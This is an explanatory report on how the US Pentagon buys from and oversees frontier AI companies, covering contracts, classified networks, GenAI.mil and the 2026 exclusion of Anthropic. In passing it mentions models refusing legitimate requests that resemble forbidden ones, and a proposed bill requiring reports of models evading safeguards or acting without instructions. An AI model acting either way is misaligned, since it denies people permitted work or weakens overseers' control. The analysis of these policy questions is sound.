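# Frontier AI companies and the defence industrial base: how governments buy from, fund, protect and control them

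## The defence industrial base and how AI companies differ from arms makers

The defence industrial base consists of the companies, workers, facilities and supply chains that a country's armed forces rely on for equipment and services. It extends well beyond arms factories. In *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022), the White House included everything from intercontinental ballistic missiles to batteries and laptops. In the United States the main buyer is the Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

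Frontier AI companies, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, have recently joined the defence industrial base. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that such developers would become a critical part of the base if the military widely adopted generative AI. The military has since done so. The Pentagon signed agreements with several developers in 2025 and 2026, and it has rolled out its GenAI.mil service to more than three million personnel, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card*, a yearly assessment of American defence innovation.

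Governments have long worked to keep arms makers solvent, secure and under control, but most of their methods are meant for suppliers that depend on government orders. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from commercial customers and private investors, which changes what a government can demand of them and what it has to offer in return.

### How the market for weapons works

The market for major weapons is close to a pure monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) notes that the Pentagon is often the only customer for a given product. The Pentagon also decides what the product will be. Military planners write a requirement, companies bid to meet it, and the winner becomes the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government and manages the subcontractors. The product then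 goes through design, prototyping, first production, testing, full production, fielding and upkeep. The Ronald Reagan Institute puts the average time to deliver a major programme at 12 years, up 18 months from 2024.

The state supervises arms makers as closely as their products. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, describes this supervision in its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Federal rules define which costs a contractor may charge to the government, and in some negotiations the contractor must certify its cost data. Officials review its accounting and purchasing systems. The government can end a contract whenever it likes, though it then generally pays the contractor's costs to date and a profit on them. Work often starts before the two sides have agreed on price and terms, and the government can then set both by itself, subject to appeal.

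In return the contractor gets steady work. Lockheed Martin ended 2025 with $193.6 billion of unfilled orders, more than two and a half years of sales at that year's rate. It has since reached seven-year agreements to triple production of one missile interceptor and quadruple production of another.

### From 51 prime contractors to five

In this system, new programmes are so rare that a company that fails to win one may have to leave the market because it cannot keep its designers and production lines going until the next. When defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, many companies left or merged. At a 1993 dinner known in the industry as the "Last Supper", Pentagon officials warned executives that there would not be enough work for all of them. During the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to 5: Lockheed Martin,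 Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

The United States had 13 makers of tactical missiles in 1990 and three by 1998, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers fell from eight to three over the same period. Shipbuilding consolidated more slowly, with the number of surface warship builders falling from eight to five and then to two by 2020. Only General Dynamics still makes tracked combat vehicles such as tanks.

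The effect on competition is easier to see in bidding than in prices. The share of Pentagon contract money awarded through competitions with at least two bidders fell from 58.3 per cent in the 2014 fiscal year to 50.1 per cent in 2020, although the pandemic made buying in 2020 unusual. For major weapons and equipment, the share has historically been only 15 to 40 per cent. Yet the Department of Defense reviewers wrote that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices, possibly because the government examines costs and negotiates prices directly, which limits what a supplier without rivals can charge. The reviewers worried more about shortages, fragile supply chains and weaker incentives to innovate.

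Suppliers further down the chain consolidated too. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* quotes an official finding that key components, such as large metal castings for ships, had three to five suppliers a decade earlier and dozens before that. Many now have only one. This creates single-source dependence, in which the buyer relies on one supplier for something it cannot replace quickly.

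### A weapons prime beside an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest frontier AI company to compare with an arms maker because it had to disclose its finances in late 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the share prospectus. Lockheed Martin had sales of $75.0 billion in all of 2025.

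Lockheed Martin depends far more on government sales than Anthropic does. Lockheed earned 72 per cent of its 2025 sales from the US government, including 63 per cent from the Pentagon. Anthropic's head of public sector sales told a federal court in March 2026 that existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth more than $150 million a year, and that the company expected more than half a billion dollars from the public sector as a whole (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Anthropic's total revenue was then running at more than $19 billion a year (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud*, 2026). On those figures, the Pentagon accounted for about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and the whole public sector for about 3 per cent.

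| | Lockheed Martin | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for research | Government customers and the company; $3.6 billion of its own money on research and capital projects in 2025 | Investors and commercial customers; $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months of 2026 |
| Revenue from government | 72% (63% from the Pentagon) | About 3% (about 1% from the Pentagon), early 2026 |
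| Product life | Decades | Months between versions |
| Ownership of the technology | Government holds rights in what it funds | Company keeps the model |
| Bargaining power | One main customer, which can impose terms; few rival suppliers | No customer above 10% of revenue |
| Ability to walk away | Would give up most of its sales | Refused Pentagon terms in 2026 and kept growing |

AI companies differ from arms makers first in who pays for invention. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that governments drove and financed most earlier military technologies, whereas commercial industry has funded and advanced AI mainly for civilian uses. Lockheed Martin's own spending on research and capital projects was just under 5 per cent of its sales. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure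 was 57 per cent of its revenue, though that covers answering customers' requests as well as training new models. Private capital supports this spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised from investors, with $131 billion on hand.

An arms maker can also sell one design for decades. Lockheed Martin still lists the C-130 transport, which first flew in 1954, among its major programmes, and the Pentagon plans to buy 2,456 F-35 fighters. By contrast, Anthropic's customers were using Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, and by November the company was selling Opus 5.5. Requirements that planners fix years ahead are poorly suited to products that change this quickly. Bowne surveyed and interviewed executives at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. They wanted quick awards, negotiated terms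 and room to revise the work as it progressed. Bowne recommended wider use of other transaction agreements, which are common for prototypes and exempt from most standard procurement rules.

When a contractor develops an invention under a government contract or with government money, the government gains certain rights in it and may let the contractor's competitors use it. Disputes over technical data are still common, and the military will pay a lot to avoid them. According to CSIS, the US Army rejected a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because it did not fully meet the requirements for open access to the design. The AI equivalent of design data is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access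 over a network. Public money paid for little of the training, so the government mostly lacks the rights that come with public funding. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the weights, so a government can run these models without the developer's help.

These differences matter most when a company and the government disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an "all lawful purposes" term, which would have let the Pentagon use its models for anything the law allows, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which lets an agency exclude the product from its systems and contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*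 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the courts have since split over the designation. Anthropic's revenue meanwhile rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, whereas a weapons prime that lost the same customer would lose most of its business.

The Pentagon still had more leverage than a 1 per cent share of revenue suggests. The Standard reported that Anthropic's finance chief told the court the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026, because defence contractors and cautious commercial customers might leave too, and that more than 100 business customers had written in with worries. Anthropic was asking a judge for relief, so its estimates are probably high, and its later growth makes the worst of them look too pessimistic. Even so, a government can apply this kind of pressure without being a large customer.

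AI companies also differ in how easily they can refuse the military. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites accounts that reached the press showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. A company with losses of that size can refuse only as long as its investors keep funding it. Google is in a different position because it has a large advertising business.

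Some newer defence companies fall between the two types. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril used private money to build products before the military ordered them, and investors value the three more highly than the five big prime contractors combined. But the 15 leading firms of this kind received only 0.8 per cent of Pentagon contract dollars in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute.

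### When a company becomes a strategic asset

A strategic asset here is a company whose failure, departure or capture would harm the country and not only its shareholders. Whether a company qualifies depends on how essential its product is, how hard the company would be to replace, and how much damage would follow if a rival state obtained what it has. The last American builder of tanks is far harder to replace than a maker of army boots. The boots are essential, but other factories could take over the order, and an enemy would gain little by copying them.

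Frontier AI companies do well on the first test if the armed forces come to depend on their models for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. On the second, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that insiders thought Anthropic's models were by far the best for warfare and that rivals might need months to come close. On the third, Foster and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that a military advantage from AI lasts only if the Pentagon can keep the same tools away from adversaries. This is harder with software than with a shipyard, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the working product and the company may not notice the theft.

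Benson Pham makes a full case for state support of AI development in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Pham, then finishing a degree in political science, assumes that developing AI with human-level ability across most tasks is a matter of supreme national interest, because China is pursuing it with state money and the American lead has narrowed to months. Pham argues that building it takes more power stations, transmission lines and permits than any company can arrange alone, and that private investors will fund too little of it because companies don't profit from some of its benefits, such as deterring an adversary. Pham's closest precedent is SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chipmakers formed in the 1980s, when Pentagon advisers feared that precision weapons depended on foreign chips. The companies paid half of its $200 million yearly budget and the Pentagon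 paid the rest. The American industry regained the world lead by the early 1990s, which Pham credits to the consortium, and SEMATECH's board later chose to give up federal funding.

A government persuaded by such arguments can guarantee a company's loans, promising to repay the lender if the company doesn't. It can invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and finance defence production. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same law to regulate developers. A government can also gradually extend its control over a company without taking ownership, which both critics and supporters call soft nationalisation. Public backing creates moral hazard, the tendency to take larger risks when someone else will bear the losses. A company that believes the state cannot let it fail has a reason to borrow more than it should.

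The main reply is that models are becoming interchangeable, so the country needs the capability but not any particular firm. Sacra reports that companies already often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a job. One legal software company moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Open-weight models add to the choice, and American hosting firms now run Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on servers in the United States.

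This evidence comes from offices and software teams, so it applies only partly to the military. A chatbot customer can switch in an afternoon, but a new model for a classified system first needs security approval and perhaps retraining on government data. A Chinese model would also be an unlikely choice for an American weapon, whoever hosts it. The number of suppliers may fall, too. CSIS warned that the cost of chips, data, energy and skilled staff pushes the industry towards consolidation, and raised the prospect of an AI "Last Supper".

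Insiders estimated that rivals would need months to catch up with Claude, whereas a typical weapons programme takes 12 years. While several American companies remain within months of each other, the case for protecting the group is much stronger than the case for rescuing any one of them. Pham's proposal is consistent with this, since it would forbid the government to pick commercial winners. The case for rescuing an individual company would grow if its competitors dropped out, or if the armed forces built so much around one model that they could not switch to another in time for a war. Theft needs separate treatment, because a second American supplier cannot recover weights that a rival state has already copied.

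### Defence and defensive work

Military buyers use "defence" to cover attack as well as protection. The Lockheed Martin division that builds missile interceptors also develops hypersonic strike weapons, and the Pentagon buys both from its defence budget. "Defensive AI work" refers only to work meant to protect, such as finding and repairing software flaws, detecting biological threats or securing AI systems themselves. Much of it has no military customer. Anthropic, for example, sells businesses a tool that searches their code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs.

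The same skill can serve an attacker, since finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. As Nolan noted, Anthropic warned investors that people could use its models to write malware and attack infrastructure. To limit this risk, it sells one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and restricts Mythos to trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Whether the work is defensive therefore depends on who has access to a model and what they do with it, not on its technical description. A government that wants to pay for protection has to write that purpose into the contract, because an order for "defence AI" could cover a system that patches a hospital's network or one that breaks into somebody else's.

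## How the military buys frontier AI

The Pentagon can buy the same AI model in several ways, and the route largely determines whose terms apply. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman compares the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). An agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product starts from the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable-use rules. An agency that adds an AI feature to software it already licenses usually keeps the terms of the old licence. An agency that orders from the master agreements of the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, gets the terms that the GSA negotiated. Officials have more room to write their own terms in a contract negotiated under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, but such contracts are slow. For its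 first large agreements with frontier AI companies, the Pentagon used other transaction agreements, which fall outside that regulation.

### Other transaction agreements

Congress first allowed the Pentagon to use other transaction agreements in 1989, for research projects at DARPA, its agency for breakthrough technologies. It later extended the power to the whole department and to prototypes and production. Pentagon commitments under prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software track.

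Most of the money goes to prototypes, which can include a proof of concept or a new military use of a commercial product, so a chatbot already on sale can qualify. The agreement must also meet one of four conditions, such as a significant role for a "nontraditional" contractor. Large, established companies can count as nontraditional. GAO includes Microsoft in this group, with $1.7 billion over four years.

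Bowne's interviews with AI executives help explain why commercial firms like other transactions. Standard defence contracts have fixed licensing rules that depend on when the contractor developed a technology, which is hard to determine for a model that keeps learning from new data. Under those contracts, developers are also expected to patent inventions made during the work, but several firms insisted on keeping their models as trade secrets. Neither rule applies to other transactions. The Pentagon can also choose a supplier after a demonstration instead of a long written proposal, and both sides can change the work as they learn what the model does well. One executive complained that defence customers checked in only monthly, which forced the firm to slow its development cycle.

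Some of the rules that companies avoid this way protect the public. Under a standard contract, the government gets default clauses, more insight into costs and a disputes law that normally keeps the contractor working while the two sides argue. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that an other transaction has no default clauses and falls outside the disputes law. The parties can add similar protections but are not required to.

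Pentagon officials take the loss of cost information seriously. In a sample of 18 weapon programmes that used prototype agreements, GAO found that ten had switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts for later development and production. Officials said standard contracts helped them see what contractors were spending and avoid paying too much. That advantage may shrink, because an annual defence bill included proposals to cut the cost data that contractors must disclose, as well as the testing their products must pass. Gledhill criticised these proposals in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*.

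An agreement without default terms also depends heavily on the people who negotiate it. Bowne warned that the Pentagon's contracting staff, especially its lawyers, would need training in both AI and this type of agreement. But *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the procurement workforce just as the strategy relies more on that workforce's judgement.

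### The four agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards on 14 July 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models (CDAO, 2025). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon had not promised to spend in full. The office wanted "agentic" tools, in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question at a time.

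Few details emerged until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to the article, the companies had agreed to do much more than supply software. An information-sharing provision in all four agreements allowed the Pentagon to brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and to give them data for testing models on military tasks. In turn, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google's work also included briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on using AI responsibly.

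Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies also agreed to forecast risks from their coming models. The reason given in the contracts is that developers know best what the next models will do, and the Pentagon needs to avoid being surprised.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. A company that forecasts the dangers of its own product has a reason to stress distant or dramatic ones, and Khlaaf said the forecasts published so far had little evidence behind them. The Pentagon's argument is partly right, because outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. That is a reason to ask the companies for forecasts, but not to rely on them alone. The contract papers list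 what the companies promised to deliver, but not whether any forecast proved accurate.

### How amendments change the purchase

A prototype agreement can expand well beyond its original terms. Later versions of the July 2025 agreements added deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

One unredacted passage, in a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003, caused a dispute. It called for "mission models" designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe this text as a draft. OpenAI told reporters that the Pentagon had proposed the wording, that the company rejected it and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

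The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes how the official account changed. The lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days after that that the correct document would follow. Both parties' denials are specific, and a mix-up in a large release of papers is plausible. But the next version, dated 27 February 2026, has the same heading on mission models and all the text beneath it is blacked out, so outsiders can't check what replaced the disputed wording. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that would rarely refuse.

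The February amendment also opened the military's classified networks to OpenAI's models. It provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the combatant commands that run operations. The next section, on "System Oversight", is entirely blacked out. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

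### Approval for classified networks

Before a model can handle military data, the Pentagon has to clear it for a network of the right sensitivity. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 covers secret information. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on classified networks at the upper two levels. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its AI. The companies agreed to deployment "for lawful operational use", and the Pentagon said it wanted to avoid being locked in to any one company.

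These agreements were less complete than the announcement suggested. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not say when the models would become available or what, if anything, it would pay.

The May agreements covered eight companies but gave the Pentagon far fewer top models to choose from. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model to the public. Michael said the Pentagon signed several suppliers because relying on any one partner was "irresponsible", and the agreements did reduce that reliance.

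### Through an integrator or a shared portal

Military staff often use a model through another company's product. Claude, for example, became available on classified networks as part of the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform built by Palantir. Palantir is the integrator, meaning that it combines the model with military data and other software and deals with the users.

Selling through an integrator adds a second contract for the model's developer. Tillipman explains that the terms governing use in the field may be in the developer's commercial agreement with the integrator, and that the developer's own contract with the Pentagon may not control those terms. A government lawyer who reads only the Pentagon contract could therefore miss a restriction, and a safeguard the developer negotiated with the Pentagon might not cover people who use the model through the integrator's software.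 By contrast, OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, where it can monitor use and update its own filters.

For everyday unclassified work, the Pentagon has its own portal, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The quarrel with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. The other two, though already available to the public, arrived only on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval took months of security testing.

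Use of the portal has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users in the first five months, and in September more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The favourable reports come mostly from officials and suppliers. The Pentagon says the portal has cut many tasks from months to days, and its officials have spoken proudly of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could set up ChatGPT for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms.

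DefenseScoop found mixed reactions and many questions among ordinary users in the month the portal opened, and it has warned that such models produce convincing text that is not always correct. The Pentagon has published counts of users, prompts and agents, but these don't show how often staff had to correct the output or whether the work improved. The portal is clearly popular for paperwork, but it is unclear how much time it saves once staff have checked the output.

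### From prototype to production

If a prototype succeeds and the Pentagon awarded the original agreement competitively, it can give the same company the follow-on production work without another competition, through either a second other transaction agreement or a standard contract. Officials value this mainly because it saves time, but it means a company that wins a fairly small trial can then receive a much larger order that its rivals cannot bid for.

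Being a commercial product did not make Microsoft's augmented-reality headset ready for soldiers, and the same could be true of AI models. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt the headset. Hardware and software problems delayed the programme, and the Army cut it back. By April 2025 the Army had committed only about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

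The line between trial and production is also harder to see with AI. A missile prototype has to go into factory production before troops can rely on it, whereas a company can give thousands more users access to a working model by changing their permissions. OpenAI appears to have moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its prototype agreement rather than a separate production award. Operational use can therefore begin before the point at which officials would normally ask whether the prototype worked and whether a standard contract would be safer.

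Congress would struggle to use the Pentagon's records to follow the change. In its report for the 2023 fiscal year, the Pentagon listed 48 standard production contracts that it said had grown out of prototype agreements. GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts. The Pentagon agreed to track such contracts systematically, but until it does, nobody can calculate how often prototype agreements lead to something the armed forces use.

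### Collaborative contracts, proposed and tried

Bowne's 2023 thesis proposed that the Pentagon attract AI firms with collaborative contracts. Officials would describe a problem instead of dictating a specification, work on it with the company and the eventual users, and negotiate ownership of the results. Bowne expected this to work because the executives in the study objected mainly to how the Pentagon bought things, and because the study found no significant evidence for the common belief that AI firms were reluctant to work with the military.

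Four leading developers signed flexible agreements in 2025, and the exchanges of information, joint exercises and repeated amendments are close to what Bowne recommended. But the contract form doesn't fully explain these deals, because the companies were becoming more willing to work with the military while the Pentagon was becoming easier to deal with. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google loosened its own restrictions a year later.

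The negotiation broke down over what the military could do with the models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This fixed the most contested term in a type of agreement whose appeal was that everything was negotiable. Anthropic refused the term, and the flexibility that had made its agreement easy to sign did not produce a compromise. Bowne had foreseen part of the difficulty and recommended that the Pentagon develop an ethical framework with industry, universities and international partners, but Hegseth issued his order before any such framework had been agreed.

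The May 2026 agreements also count against Bowne's theory. Executives in the study strongly preferred negotiated terms, yet eight companies accepted deployment for "lawful operational use" after seeing the government punish a competitor for refusing similar wording. Competition may explain their acceptance better than contract design does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Collaborative contracts probably helped bring AI firms in, but they could not settle a disagreement about the use of force, and the Pentagon did not need every firm's consent. Some of the eight may also have won concessions in their detailed terms, which the Pentagon has not published.

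### What Congress and the public can see

Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July 2026 that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had made any company an offer that it denied to Anthropic, why it had chosen Reflection, and how it tested competing models for accuracy. She set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers as far as possible.

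Warren's underlying complaint is that private agreements now settle matters normally decided through public lawmaking. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and objects that such rules bind only the parties that signed them, who can change them without a vote. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced new wording on domestic surveillance for its agreement after a public backlash, and Altman posted it on social media.

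The government has real reasons for withholding some of this. A description of an AI tool for intelligence analysis could show an adversary what the military is looking for, and a detailed list of deliverables could reveal a company's unreleased products to its competitors. Confidentiality also helps attract AI firms to these agreements, because many guard their models as trade secrets.

Those reasons are weaker for general terms, such as who may use a model, what they may use it for, and who settles disputes. OpenAI has published some of its own contract language on these terms, so at least some of it can apparently be public without harm. Neither reason explains keeping the terms from Congress, whose defence and intelligence committees routinely handle classified material.

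A Senate bill would require large AI contractors to disclose more, though only to the Pentagon. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and any sabotage, theft or worrying behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and a serious flaw in a model within seven days.

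The bill was still a proposal on 8 October. It is most likely to become law through the defence authorisation bill, which Congress normally passes each year. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes insider-threat reporting by AI contractors as part of Banks's work on that legislation. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered a milder House version built around voluntary guidance. The defence bill was still open in early November. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks and utilities were then pressing Congress to use it for an unrelated cybersecurity measure.

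If the bill passed, the Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, which matters because its standard procurement rules don't apply. The $100 million threshold could leave gaps. Its reach depends largely on whether it counts a contract's ceiling or the money spent, and a developer whose model reaches the military mainly through an integrator might not meet it. The bill would also do little to address Warren's complaint, because the reports would go to the same department that has so far not disclosed the contract terms.

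## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the limits on military use

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. They applied different statutes, but also took different views of the danger that a supplier's own rules can pose to a military that relies on its model.

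### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer that wants to prohibit some military uses can do so in a contract, in its usage policy or in the model's training. Neither party can change a signed contract alone. If the military broke the terms, the developer could sue or stop supplying new models, but only after the prohibited use had happened.

A usage policy is a set of rules that a company writes for its customers. The company can revise the rules or relax them for one customer, but they bind a buyer only if the buyer's contract includes them. Anthropic relaxed its policy for the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass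 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

Only the developer can change the limits trained into a closed model, and it does so by training a new version. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court says that Anthropic blocks Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it on a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Trained limits work even when the user has never read the contract, but they are harder to predict than contract terms because a model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one.

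Developers can also run filters alongside a model to check requests as they arrive. A company that hosts its own model can change these filters at any time. Anthropic couldn't do that with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users. Claude Gov's only such safeguard recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see, and the safeguard couldn't block anything. The Pentagon also tested each new version and decided when to install it.

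### How the negotiation failed

The Pentagon had previously accepted Anthropic's two limits. While they were in force, it vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it to support top secret projects. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful purposes" term ("all lawful uses" in the court papers). The term would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

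Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, for different reasons. On surveillance, it believed that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have met its concern unless the law itself changed. On weapons, it objected that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Better models might eventually resolve that objection.

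The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the two sides were arguing about who would have the final say, not about any planned operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts from December to early March. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a 4 December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. A commander would have good reason to object to that. Amodei publicly denied seeking any control over operations, and Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for restrictions beyond its usage policy.

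Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

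The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban that on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

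Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and Pentagon officials then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and move to other models. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" term but said the agreement still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. It cited existing law and Pentagon policy, its own filters and its plan to run the models in the cloud as safeguards for these limits.

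Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a customer, so his judgement deserves some caution. But Anthropic's objection on surveillance applies to the terms OpenAI announced in February, because their limit on surveillance depends on existing law and so gives little protection where the law has gaps.

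OpenAI nevertheless kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because OpenAI hosts the models itself. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have cared most about having the contractual right to decide.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on a 2010 defence procurement provision, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose main power is in 41 U.S.C. 4713. A Lawfare commentary found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

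Section 4713 defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The interference can come at any stage from design to retirement, but its purpose must be to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information it handles.

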